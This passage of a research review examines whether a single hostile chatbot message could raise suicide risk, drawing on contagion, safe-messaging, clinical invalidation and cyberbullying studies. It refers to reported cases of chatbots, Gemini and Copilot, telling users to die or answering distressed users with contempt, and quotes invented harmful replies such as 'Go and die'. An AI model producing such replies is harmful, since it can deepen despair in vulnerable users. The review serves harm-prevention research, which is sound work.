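Normalisation fits a little better. News coverage can imply that suicide is something people in trouble do, while the Gemini message presented death as something the reader owed to society. Such a demand might be more persuasive than an example because it comes with a reason, or less persuasive because it doesn't come from anyone the reader respects.

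The main argument for expecting a larger effect is that the message addresses the reader personally. Someone who reads about a celebrity has to see a parallel with their own life, and most readers see none. The Gemini message was about the reader, so there was no parallel to find. If contagion is stronger when people feel that a story is about someone like them, a message about the reader could have an even stronger effect. None of the contagion studies described here tested this, because news reports do not address individual readers.

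Websites that encourage self-harm are more like an abusive chatbot message than reports of suicide are, because they urge the act. *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) notes that earlier research had linked such sites to poorer mental health, but mostly by questioning people at a single point in time, which leaves open which came first. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026), a paper on copycat violence, argues that vulnerable people are more likely to seek out material that matches their state of mind. Exposure and later behaviour can therefore be correlated even if the material had no effect.

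Unlike visitors to such websites, users who receive an isolated hostile output did not go looking for it. If these outputs occur at random, comparing users who received one with users who did not would be much fairer than comparing visitors to such websites with everyone else. But they may not occur at random. The hostile Copilot replies of 2024 came in conversations where the users appeared to be in distress, and if abuse is more likely in such conversations, this comparison would be confounded too.

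The amount of exposure also differs. Coverage of Robin Williams's death lasted for months, and people live with a friend's suicide for years. A hostile message takes less than a minute to read, although a person may return to it many times.

Some of these differences could make a hostile message more dangerous than celebrity suicide news, and others less, so the celebrity figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit for such a message. Still, the research makes it hard to argue that a stranger's words can never contribute to a death. If news about someone they have never met can lead some readers to act within days, a message about the reader could conceivably do so too. These studies cannot show how often that would happen.

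### What an average hides

Even for news reports, a rate ratio of 1.13 does not mean that each reader's risk rises by 13%, because the ratio compares deaths in whole populations, which include people who never saw the news. Pitman and colleagues point out that the people who died may not have seen it. The ratio is also a net figure, so if coverage led some people to seek help, their survival would offset some of the additional deaths.

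The effect may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose that news affects only some people, and that without it they would have accounted for a share *w* of all suicides. If the news multiplies their risk by *r* and changes nothing for anybody else, then

population rate ratio = 1 + *w*(*r* − 1).

A ratio of 1.10 could mean that everyone's risk rose by 10% (*w* = 1, *r* = 1.1). It could also mean that the risk doubled in a group that accounts for a tenth of suicides (*w* = 0.1, *r* = 2), or rose sixfold in a group that accounts for a fiftieth (*w* = 0.02, *r* = 6). These three cases cannot be distinguished from the total number of deaths, which would be the same in each.

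Other evidence also suggests that the effect is uneven. In South Korea, where suicides rose by 19% overall, Ha and Yang found a rise of 34% among people aged 10 to 29 and none among those over 70. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which media stories about suicide worsened mood and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had contemplated suicide before. *Suicidal Thoughts and Knowing Someone Who Died by Suicide Among Adults* describes a 2023 survey of American adults in which 5.3% had seriously thought about suicide in the previous year, so this group is not tiny. In the same survey, 42.4% knew someone who had died by suicide, so even an exposure with an odds ratio of about three leaves the great majority of people alive and without suicidal thoughts.

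Self-reported effects also vary from person to person. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* reports a survey of 3,549 people, just over half of whom had come across such content. Most of those said it had worsened their mood, and a minority said they had harmed themselves as a result. People are not always right about why they harmed themselves, and some had probably been searching for the content. But if hostile messages affect people as unevenly, a company comparing all recipients with all other users might find almost no difference in serious outcomes, even if the message had been dangerous for the few already thinking about suicide.

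## Which words about suicide do harm, and which do not?

Research on the Werther effect led public health bodies to write rules, known as *safe messaging*, for speaking about suicide in public. The rules are meant to reduce imitation and encourage people to seek help. Neither the rules nor the evidence supports the idea that a chatbot is safest if it never mentions suicide.

### The rules and what supports them

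The most widely used rules come from the World Health Organization (WHO). *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth edition of its guide for journalists, lists what to do and what to avoid, and reviews the research. The table lists the main rules and the strongest type of evidence for each.

| Rule | Best evidence | Finding or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell stories of people who coped with a suicidal crisis | Randomised trials | Suicidal ideation falls slightly |
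| Leave out the method | Observation | Suicides by the reported method rise |
| Leave out the location | Observation | Imitation has followed reports about well-known places |
| Avoid prominent or repeated stories | Observation | Heavier coverage precedes larger rises |
| Avoid repeating myths about suicide | Observation | Suicides rose after stories that reinforced them |
| Leave out suicide notes | Observation, but little of it | Stories mentioning a note were linked to the start of youth suicide clusters |
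| Say where to find help | Observation | Calls to an American helpline rose 6.9% while a song named after its number was popular |
| Never present suicide as normal or as a solution | Mostly expert judgement | Readers may come to see it as an option |
| Avoid blaming a single cause | Expert judgement | Readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died |
| Write "died by suicide", not "committed suicide" | Expert judgement | "Committed" suggests a crime and adds to stigma |

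Only the first rule is based on trials, partly because testing the prohibitions would mean showing people coverage that might harm them. The lack of trials is therefore not evidence against the prohibitions.

Some cities and countries have introduced guidelines for reporting on suicide and tracked suicides afterwards. The best-known example is Vienna, where newspapers changed how they covered suicides in one public setting. According to WHO, suicides in that setting fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022), in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*, put the fall in that setting at 84%. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, but WHO also reports that when Austria distributed its guidelines nationally, suicides fell most in the regions where the press cooperated most closely. Scotti Requena,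 Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, reviewed similar research from several countries, but they also had to rely on before-and-after studies and analyses of trends.

Young people discussing suicide with friends online need different advice than journalists do. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, published the #chatsafe guidelines for them in 2018, and *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) revised them. Both versions come from Delphi studies, in which experts rate proposed statements over several rounds, and the statements that most of them endorse become the guidelines. This method shows what experts agree on, but not whether following their advice prevents harm.

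### Does asking about suicide plant the idea?

WHO calls it a myth that talking about suicide encourages it. The evidence on this is better than on most of the rules, because researchers can ethically ask some people about suicide and not others.

DeCou and Schumann's *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles that followed people after researchers assessed them for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and found no significant sign that the assessment itself caused harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues' *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (2018) reviewed 18 studies that asked participants about suicide or showed them material about it. Suicidal ideation fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour was 0.71. The fall in ideation was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults.

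Those falls do not prove that asking helps, because Blades and colleagues report changes from before the exposure to after it, and people who join a study at a low point often improve anyway. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, either immediately or later, but they want more trials with a low risk of bias before anyone firmly rules out harm.

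Children might be more suggestible than adults. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study by Hennefield and colleagues (2026), who screened 192 Missouri children, aged ten on average, for a year. They screened the 124 children with a history of suicidal thoughts weekly and the other 68 monthly. Among the children with that history, 7% of screens were positive, and the odds of a positive screen did not rise over the year (odds ratio 0.99 for each step in time, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.00).

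The result for the 68 children without such a history is less certain. Their odds ratio was 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09), which is not significant but would add up over many steps if it were real. Only 1.6% of their screens were positive, about 13 at most, so a few answers could have changed the result. The study is good evidence that repeated questions do not steadily make things worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of the first question, because it had no group of children who were never asked.

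Asking about suicide can be safe on average and still be unwelcome. In *From the Editor*, Gratzer quotes an anonymous medical student who has been suicidal and wonders whether people ask to understand her or to protect themselves. She has learned that she may lose some of her freedom if she answers too honestly. A chatbot that asks about suicide and then pastes in a standard warning could easily leave a user with the same suspicion about why it asked.

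### Stories of people who coped

The *Papageno effect* is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people coping with a crisis. It is named after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives. The first evidence came in 2010, when Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates fell slightly after such reports in areas where they reached much of the population.

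*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of later randomised trials. Its main analysis covered six trials, in which 633 people with some vulnerability to suicide received either a story of recovery or something unrelated to suicide. Suicidal ideation was 0.22 standard deviations lower in the story group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39), so the average person in that group had less ideation than about 59% of the comparison group. The longest follow-up was four weeks. The stories had no clear effect on people's willingness to seek help, although WHO is more hopeful about this in its guide.

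Two of this research group's trials are especially relevant because their participants were at high risk. In *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019) recruited 266 adults who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year. One group read an article of about 500 words in which a woman described how a crisis line had helped her. A second group read an interview with an expert, and a third read about a campaign to rebuild a railway line. All three articles advertised the crisis line, so the trial could test the effect of the woman's story separately from that of the advertisement.

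A week later, suicide risk was slightly lower in the group that had read the woman's story than in the railway group (effect size 0.18). The researchers measured risk by how much importance people gave to various reasons for living. The expert interview had no significant effect. The benefit of the woman's story was somewhat larger for people who had recently attempted suicide (0.23), but the three groups included only 51 of them. More than half of all participants did not complete the final questionnaire.

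The other trial is less reassuring. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues gave a similar article to some of 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital. Patients with depression or another mood disorder who read it had slightly less suicidal ideation a week later than similar patients who read an unrelated article (effect size 0.15). Among patients with other diagnoses, ideation was slightly higher right after reading (0.19). The story also briefly lowered patients' mood. The trial excluded anyone at imminent risk of self-harm, so it cannot show how the people in most danger would have reacted.

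Results in other groups vary as well. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) showed 299 teenagers either a video about a boy who got help for suicidal thoughts or an unrelated video. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* reports that the video about the boy reduced suicidal ideation and made viewers more willing to seek help, and that results differ from video to video. *The STORY MINE Digital Recovery Narrative Intervention for Personal Recovery* reports a pilot trial of recovery stories for people in mental health care, in which hope and confidence fell slightly in the group that received the stories. The fall was much smaller after excluding two participants who went through a crisis during the trial.

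Evidence on deaths is observational and harder to interpret. The American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the number of the national suicide prevention line. WHO cites a study that found about 9,000 more calls to the line and 245 (5.5%) fewer suicides than expected during the 34 days when the song drew the most attention. Notredame, Saint-Dizier and colleagues, in *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae’s song L’enfer*, found no increase in helpline calls after Stromae sang on French television about his suicidal thoughts. They recommend adding prevention messages to such testimony.

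Gratzer also summarises a 2026 study of news reports that the singer Jon Bon Jovi had helped to dissuade a woman in Tennessee from suicide. The state recorded 106 suicides that September, 22% below the expected 136. But the event took place on 11 September, so if suicides ran at the expected rate for the first ten days, they must have fallen by about a third in the remaining 20. That is about six times the percentage fall after Logic's song, so chance or some other cause probably explains part of it.

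The trials of recovery stories come closer to testing a single message than anything in the research on contagion. They show that two pages of text can reduce suicidal ideation in vulnerable people, usually slightly, and that the effect can last at least a week. A hostile message could plausibly increase ideation, though not necessarily by the same amount, because the stories were longer than a typical insult and carefully written.

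### Scoring a text with TEMPOS

Sorensen and colleagues developed TEMPOS to measure how well a news article follows the American version of the rules. A rater gives the article 0, 1 or 2 points on each of ten criteria, where 2 means that it follows the rule fully. The criteria are:

- how the article frames suicide;
- whether it sticks to facts;
- stigmatising language;
- details of the method or scene;
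- details of a suicide note;
- pictures;
- reasons and risk factors;
- sensational language;
- glamorisation;
- information about where to find help.

If *n* criteria do not apply, the rater leaves them out, and the score is

TEMPOS score = 100 × points awarded ÷ (20 − 2*n*).

All criteria carry equal weight, so an article that described a method in detail and gave no source of help, but was otherwise faultless, would receive 16 of 20 points, or 80%. That is higher than the 74.7% average for the 220 articles that Sorensen and colleagues scored after two celebrity suicides in 2018. They acknowledge that some failures are probably more dangerous than others and suggest that a later version could weight the criteria differently.

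Raters also agreed more about facts than about meaning. Their agreement was 0.94 for details of the method, 0.51 for framing and 0.17 for glamorisation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The last figure is low partly because few of the articles glamorised suicide. Even so, people who grade chatbot replies by their meaning are likely to disagree.

### Four invented replies

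The following replies are invented. The second column shows what a simple keyword filter would do if it blocked any reply containing "suicide", "kill" or "die".

| Reply | Keyword filter | What the rules imply |
|---|---|---|
| "You sound exhausted. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" | Blocks it | Acceptable, and studies of asking support it |
| "You're an idiot and this is a stupid question." | Lets it through | Nothing, because it is not about suicide |
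| "Go and die." | Blocks it | Unacceptable, though no rule for journalists mentions it |
| "If you weren't here, your family's troubles would be over." | Lets it through | Unacceptable, because it presents death as a solution |

The filter blocks the caring question and lets through the claim that death would solve a family's problems. That claim is false and dangerous. A suicide leaves a family grieving, and studies of bereaved relatives suggest that it may also raise their own risk of suicide. A longer list of keywords would not fix the filter, because the fourth reply uses only everyday words and programmers routinely ask chatbots how to "kill" a process, meaning stop a program.

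One of Hennefield and colleagues' screening questions, for example, asked children whether, in the past week, they had felt that others would be better off if they were dead. The fourth reply expresses almost the same idea, perceived burdensomeness. But a child can answer no to the question, and the answer helps an adult identify who may need help, while the reply presents the belief as true. Phrasing something as a question is not enough to make it safe. A taunt asking why the user is still alive would also be a question about suicide, but no screening study supports asking it.

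There is some evidence for the rule against presenting suicide as a solution, though less than for the rule about methods. In their paper on psychiatric patients, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues mention that suicides rose after educational materials described suicide as a way of coping with adversity.

### Where the rules run out

WHO wrote its guide for people addressing an audience. Much of it concerns headlines, photographs and story placement, which have no counterpart in a chat. Its advice is for well-meaning writers who might be careless, so it doesn't forbid telling a reader to die. Its closest warnings are about websites that encourage suicide and about bullying on social media. The #chatsafe guidelines cover communication that is closer to a private conversation, but they are also advice for people who want to communicate safely.

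TEMPOS shows how badly the rules fit abuse. "Go and die" describes no method, quotes no suicide note and includes no pictures. A rater who gave full marks on all three counts would award the message six points out of 20 before considering what it means.

The rules do not cover plain insults, so a reply can comply with all of them and still humiliate a user who is close to a crisis. They also don't establish whether "Go and die" is worse than the gentler claim about the user's family, which any system of severity tiers would have to settle. The instruction is more shocking but easier to dismiss as a malfunction. The claim gives a reason for dying, and a user who already feels like a burden may believe it.

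In the studies on asking about suicide, researchers or clinicians asked the questions, usually with some plan for what to do if the answer was yes. These studies do not show what happens when a chatbot asks a user about suicide and then insults them in the next reply.

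## What follows when a clinician says something harmful?

Clinicians sometimes respond with disbelief or contempt when a person tells them about suicidal thoughts or seeks treatment after self-harm. Such responses can cause *iatrogenic harm*, which is harm that comes from the help or care itself. A clinician's cruel or careless remark is more like a hostile chatbot message than news of a suicide is, because it addresses one person, who is often at high risk and was expecting help.

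### How a few words undermine a patient

Most research on such remarks relies on what patients remember, but Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues (2023) used video recordings in *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*. From 46 recorded assessments in an English emergency department, they chose three in which mental health staff clearly and repeatedly doubted the patient's account and compared them with two in which staff accepted it. Because they picked clear examples, their study shows how staff undermine patients but not how often.

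The researchers went through the conversations line by line, noting pauses and interruptions as well as words. They recognised several techniques from studies of police interviews and courtroom questioning. The examples in the table are their own simplified versions.

| Reply to a patient who says they feel suicidal | How it undermines them |
|---|---|
| "Didn't you tell your General Practitioner you were coping okay?" | Implies that the patient's story is inconsistent |
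| "But you've felt like this before and you got through it, right?" | Invites a "yes" that can then count against the patient |
| "But overall you've been coping okay." | Replaces the patient's description with another |
| "Really?" | Questions the account openly |
| Silence while the clinician writes notes | Leaves the statement unacknowledged |

One patient, called Patrick in the study, came to hospital on the advice of his university's counselling service. When he said he felt miserable, a practitioner replied that he smiled as he talked, so there were clearly times when he was not miserable. Another asked about his plans for that evening and, when Patrick mentioned some sports club events, asked whether they could "safely say" that he would not end his life. Patrick answered that he would not have done it that night. The practitioner repeated this without the words "that night" and suggested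 that the counsellors had misunderstood Patrick, who then had to insist that he was suicidal.

Laura came in after a suicide attempt and said she had meant to die. The practitioner asked what she had expected to happen when she phoned a health service afterwards, as though calling for help proved she had not meant it. She explained that part of her had wanted to die and part of her had not. He talked over her and kept suggesting she had acted on impulse. She never fully agreed, but the letter to her doctor said she had acted "impulsively", and she got no referral to specialist care.

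None of these remarks is an insult, and most would sound harmless alone. Bergen and colleagues argue that the remarks had their effect by building on one another, and that patients find them hard to challenge because they are so subtle. An isolated hostile chatbot message is overt and stands alone. A user whom a chatbot tells to die at least knows that something has gone wrong, while a patient may leave an assessment like Laura's wondering whether the distress was real.

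The recordings do contain some evidence that a single reply matters. A patient called Emily described a suicidal thought and then stopped, although the practitioner nodded and gave her a chance to go on. When the practitioner said that it was a scary thought, she agreed and disclosed several more. This is only one conversation, but a few words apparently changed what she was willing to say next. A contemptuous reply at the same moment could plausibly have ended the disclosure.

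### What patients say a remark did to them

Tan, Shahwan and colleagues (2024), in *How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury?*, interviewed 20 psychiatric outpatients in Singapore, aged 17 to 29, who had injured themselves without intending to die. Three described harsh criticism or judgment by professionals. One said staff accused patients of "being attention seeking", and that after such comments "the person would just go back and hurt themselves". Another recalled a doctor who asked her age and then whether self-injury was a responsible thing to do. She cried and stopped going to that hospital.

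Bland replies could also hurt. Ten of the 20 participants said professionals had offered solutions without understanding what they needed. One patient's doctor told her that everything was fine and that he would see her in two weeks. She felt he was not taking her seriously, and said this made her want to injure herself more badly, to show him. Half of the participants also described helpful responses, such as a calm nurse or a counsellor who listened.

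People can remember such encounters for years. In *Young adults looking back at their experiences of treatment and care* (Andersson, Svensson and colleagues, 2024), 26 Swedish women aged 20 to 22 discussed the care they had received for self-injury about five years earlier. One still remembered a professional describing her injuries as "only" superficial. Some recalled an urge to hurt themselves more seriously so that staff would believe them. However, those who had felt judged often could not say what the professional had said or done, and several barely remembered their treatment at all. People seem to remember feeling judged for longer than they remember the words, which makes it hard to trace the harm to one sentence.

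*Professional Care Experiences of Persons With Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (Hechinger and Fringer, 2021) combined 12 interview studies of 176 people who had considered or attempted suicide. Most had found hospital care helpful. But impersonal or indifferent staff left some of them lonely and anxious, and some felt like a burden, which the interpersonal theory links to the desire to die. In one of the studies, with 18 Swedish patients, those who felt that staff did not acknowledge them sometimes wanted to go home or even attempted suicide again. In two others, patients who did not trust staff stopped seeking their help.

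These interviews show that some patients see a direct connection between how a professional treated them and what they did next, but not how common this is. Tan and colleagues recruited people who were still attending a psychiatric hospital, so they could not have included anyone who had left care for good because of a remark. Similarly, Bergen and colleagues had no follow-up interview with Laura, which they say was often the case when someone had a bad experience of the assessment.

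### Do clinicians' feelings predict later suicidal thoughts?

Researchers have also asked clinicians how they feel about suicidal patients and then checked how the patients fared. *Countertransference towards suicidal patients* (Michaud, Greenway and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten studies of these feelings, known as countertransference, covering about 700 professionals and 2,247 patients. Five of the studies examined what happened to patients later, and all five linked clinicians' negative feelings to patients' suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

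The evidence from these five studies is weaker than it sounds. The same New York team carried out four of them. The review describes all five as high quality, but by its own scores only two are. One of the five followed 59 hospital patients, and only six attempted suicide. In another, therapists already knew the outcome when they rated their feelings about patients who had died or attempted suicide.

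Only one of the five studies assessed therapists' behaviour rather than their feelings. Independent raters listened to recorded psychotherapy sessions with 53 patients, 31 of them suicidal, and noted when therapists were defensive or dogmatic or confronted patients inappropriately. Patients whose therapists avoided these errors tended to become less suicidal faster. But the therapies lasted three years on average, so this result concerns a pattern of behaviour, not a single remark.

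*Emotional Responses to Suicidal Patients* (Barzilay, Yaseen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the five studies. 48 clinicians, mostly trainee psychiatrists, met 346 outpatients for the first time. After each meeting, the clinician answered ten questions, such as whether they liked the patient, felt devalued or had to force themselves to connect. More negative answers correlated at 0.22 with the patient's suicidal ideation a month later, and at 0.12 with a combined measure of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Squaring these correlations shows that the clinician's reaction could account for about 5% of the variation in the first measure and 1.4% in the second.

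Even those small shares probably overstate the clinician's influence. The clinician's reaction had almost the same correlation (0.21) with the suicidal ideation patients reported when they joined the study, and the later figures aren't adjusted for it. Clinicians may have found it harder to be with patients who were already more suicidal. The average reaction score was also only 9 out of 40, so the study includes little open dislike comparable to a hostile chatbot message.

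*Associations between clinicians' emotional responses, therapeutic alliance, and patient suicidal ideation* (2020) found that clinicians' negative feelings were linked to patients' later suicidal ideation at least partly through how patients viewed the therapeutic alliance, or working relationship. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, reports that the clinicians' feelings had no direct effect. Patients therefore seem to be affected by the coldness they perceive, which matters because clinicians can hide what they feel. However, a patient's perception is not independent evidence of what the clinician did, because a hopeless patient may see coldness in a kind clinician.

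### Crisis lines

Researchers can listen to crisis-line calls live, so they need not rely on anyone's memory. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) reports on 2,611 monitored calls to 14 American centres and found that the quality of help varied greatly from one centre to another.

*Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, by Mishara and Daigle, covers 617 calls that 110 volunteers took from suicidal people. Callers' mood improved in 14% of the calls, and their suicidal urgency fell in 27%. In 68%, the volunteer and the caller reached an agreement, known as a contract, and according to the follow-up data, callers kept more than half of these. Most calls ended without a measurable improvement in mood or urgency, but these figures do not distinguish callers who stayed the same from callers who got worse.

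On average, crisis-line callers feel better after the call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less suicidal distress after the call in all nine crisis-line studies it covered. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports significant falls in suicidality during calls by 1,085 suicidal people. But suicidality could easily fall on average even if bad calls hurt a small number of people. Only 35% of the 1,085 callers took part in the follow-up, and those who had hung up in distress were probably less willing to talk to the service's researchers again.

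Psychiatric News (2025) describes a more recent survey of people who had called the American national suicide prevention line. About 59% had not thought of killing themselves since the call. Suicidal thoughts came back less often among those who rated their counsellor's behaviour more highly. Good counselling may have caused the difference, but people who feel better may also remember their counsellor more fondly.

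### Psychotherapy and an experiment on invalidation

In surveys, psychotherapy patients often report negative effects, but these seldom involve abuse. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, a survey of a random national sample, 56.6% of patients reported at least one negative effect they blamed on their treatment. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which may be a painful part of effective therapy. Few patients reported shame related to their treatment, but those who did usually blamed the treatment for it.

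*No pain, no gain revisited* reports that 69% of about 80 patients had had a negative experience by the middle of their therapy. None reported verbal abuse by the therapist. But even if nearly 4% of patients were abused, a sample of that size would have a one in twenty chance of including none of them. A mid-treatment survey would also miss patients who had already left therapy.

Neither survey shows what makes harm more likely. *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had finished treatment for anxiety or depression at 50 English health trusts, because there was so little evidence on that question.

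An experiment does not rely on people's memories and can control what they hear. In *The who and what of validation*, researchers aroused negative emotions in participants, then gave them validating and invalidating responses. Psychologists call a response *invalidating* if it treats someone's feelings as wrong or unimportant. The researchers expected invalidation to intensify fear, sadness and shame, especially in people who have trouble managing their emotions. Neither heart rate nor skin conductance, a measure of sweating, showed the expected pattern. The one clear change was a fall in heart rate among people whose strongest emotion was anger. These physical data do not support a strong immediate effect, but they also do not show that brief invalidation is harmless, because heart rate and sweating are not direct measures of hurt or suicidal thinking.

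### Why the remark is hard to blame

Patrick returned to the emergency department twice in the three months after his assessment, once with suicidal thoughts and once after a suicide attempt. The practitioners' doubts may have made him worse, but so may the lack of treatment, since he left with only a self-help website and his existing counselling. Or he may have been so unwell that he would have attempted suicide however kindly he was assessed. Harmful remarks often come with rushed or inadequate care, so to isolate their effect, a study would have to compare patients who got the same treatment but heard different words.

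The patient's condition also affects how staff behave. In *Clinicians’ Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders* (Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues, 2022), 30 professionals rated their reactions to 321 patients, most of them in an emergency ward. More severe suicidal ideation predicted more negative reactions, even after allowing for personality disorders. If such patients also hear more unkind remarks, they will have worse outcomes than other patients even if the remarks have no effect. Bergen and colleagues suggest that the influence can run both ways, because a patient who senses doubt may describe their symptoms more dramatically, which makes the practitioner more sceptical.

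Researchers could get around this by using the differences between clinicians. In the study by Barzilay and colleagues, between 16% and 40% of the variation in answers to each question came from the clinician rather than the patient, so some clinicians react more negatively to almost everyone. If a clinic assigned new patients to whoever was free, researchers could fairly compare patients who happened to see a harsher clinician with those who saw a kinder one. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

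Harm from an isolated hostile chatbot message is somewhat easier to attribute to the words themselves than harm from a clinician's remark, because the message does not come with a missed referral and, if it is unprompted, is not a reaction to how ill the user is.

### Immediate distress and later avoidance

Patients describe two kinds of harm. The first is immediate shame, anger or a stronger urge to self-harm. The second is that they stop asking for help. Patrick said he would not have gone back to the emergency department by himself, and that the counselling service had brought him there both times. Another patient, Sasha, asked the same department for help with an eating disorder and felt some people did not take her seriously. With her parents' encouragement, she kept looking for help, but she began specialist treatment only three months later, after losing much more weight.

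The second kind of harm can be serious even if the first soon passes. Suppose that a remark puts off a share *q* of people who would otherwise have sought help, and that the help would have lowered their risk of a suicide attempt by an amount *b*. Then

added absolute risk = *q* × *b*.

In an invented example, a clinician's remark leads one patient in ten to give up on help that would have reduced their risk of a suicide attempt over the next year from 4% to 3%. The remark then adds 0.1 percentage points to the average risk, or ten attempts per 10,000 patients. This holds even if nobody is still upset the next day, so a study that only measured mood for a week would miss the harm. The added risk is zero for people who would never have sought help, and small if the available help does little good.

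### How much of this applies to a chatbot

A clinician's words matter partly because patients assume that clinicians know which problems are serious, and because clinicians decide who gets treatment. Laura lost a referral when her practitioner decided that she had acted on impulse. A chatbot cannot take treatment away from anyone, and a user can close the chat window.

A crisis-line volunteer is a better comparison to a chatbot than a clinician is, because the volunteer is also a stranger who has no control over the caller's treatment and may speak to the caller only once. But the crisis-line results cover good and mediocre help, and don't separate out callers whom a volunteer insulted.

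Whether the user has disclosed distress also matters. Patients in these studies were hurt when they described their distress and someone doubted or dismissed it. Vidhay Reddy had asked Gemini about homework, so he had disclosed nothing for the chatbot to dismiss. The Copilot replies of 2024 are much closer to the clinical cases, because those users had presented themselves as unwell or suicidal and the chatbot answered with indifference or worse.

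For some users, a chatbot's lack of authority may be little protection. Hechinger and Fringer describe people who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts because they feared judgment or being forced into hospital. Some hoped that others would notice without being told. Such a person might well try telling a chatbot first, since it seems to carry neither risk. A contemptuous reply could convince them that people would react the same way, or that they should talk to a friend instead of a machine. We can't tell from the clinical studies which is more common, because they did not examine disclosures to chatbots. But if some users do conclude that people would react the same way, avoidance is a greater worry than distress for this group, because the insult might end their only attempt to tell anyone even if it stops hurting within a day.

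## What happens to people who are bullied online or urged to kill themselves?

Unlike clinicians, who rarely set out to hurt their patients, online bullies usually mean to cause harm, and some tell their victims to die. Their messages are therefore closer in content to Gemini's than anything a patient is likely to hear in hospital. There is also plenty of research on *cyberbullying*, which is bullying by text message, social media or other electronic means. *Umbrella review of meta-analyses* (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024) drew on 56 meta-analyses about victims of cyberbullying.

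### Cyberbullying and suicidality

*Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 articles covering 156,384 people under 25. The table compares victims of cyberbullying with other young people.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 16 | 2.15 (1.70 to 2.71) |
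| Self-harm | 11 | 2.35 (1.65 to 3.34) |
| Suicide attempt | 10 | 2.57 (1.69 to 3.90) |

An earlier meta-analysis by van Geel and colleagues (2014) put the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts at 3.12, but John and colleagues included 13 more studies. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio overstates the relative risk. If 15% of other teenagers had suicidal thoughts, an odds ratio of 2.15 would mean that about 27.5% of victims did, which is 1.8 times the rate.

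The results vary widely between studies, with I² above 90% for all three outcomes, so each figure is an average over very different kinds of abuse. Only one study included deaths by suicide, and it compared whole countries and counted suicides together with accidents and killings.

Newer reviews have found much the same. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents*, which covers all kinds of bullying, cites pooled odds ratios of 2.23 and 2.34 for suicidal ideation, close to the figure for cyberbullying. In *Study of the Relationship Between Cyberbullying and Mental Health in Adolescents*, Casaña Mohedo, Murillo-Llorente and colleagues (2026) concluded that girls and LGBTQ+ adolescents were more susceptible to severe consequences such as suicidal ideation.

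### One message or many

Researchers usually define bullying as repeated aggression against someone who cannot easily defend themselves, so a single message would not count. But most of the studies that John and colleagues reviewed identified victims with a single yes-or-no question. Several used an American survey in which teenagers report whether they have "ever been electronically bullied" in the past 12 months. A teenager could answer yes after receiving one cruel message or after receiving them every night.

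The pooled figures are therefore compatible with almost any effect of a single message, including none. If half of the victims had experienced one incident that did them no lasting harm, the other half would need about 3.3 times the usual risk of suicidal ideation to produce the average odds ratio of 2.15, treated here as a relative risk for simplicity.

John and colleagues also left out some of the evidence on rare abuse. Where a study graded abuse as happening rarely, sometimes or often, they used the middle group. They excluded one study because it measured whether people had ever felt hurt by a message they saw online, which might have happened only once and might not have been aimed at them. That was reasonable in a review of bullying, but few studies come closer to measuring the effect of a single message.

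A few studies compare lighter with heavier abuse. *A Social-Ecological Approach*, a South Korean study, cites earlier research in which 35% of students with a low level of cyberbullying reported suicidal ideation, against 52.4% of those with a high level, so the odds were about twice as high in the second group. John and colleagues mention research on school bullying that found even less-than-weekly bullying was associated with suicidal ideation (odds ratio 2.79) and suicide attempts (2.66). But "less than weekly" can still mean dozens of incidents a year.

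*Recognizing the Frequency of Exposure to Cyberbullying in Children*, a survey of 3,267 Serbian schoolchildren, comes closest to isolating a single incident. It separates children who experienced cyberbullying "once or twice" in the past couple of months from those who experienced it more often, but it covers health problems and risky behaviour in general. None of these studies compares suicidality after exactly one hostile message with suicidality after none.

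### Does the bullying cause the harm?

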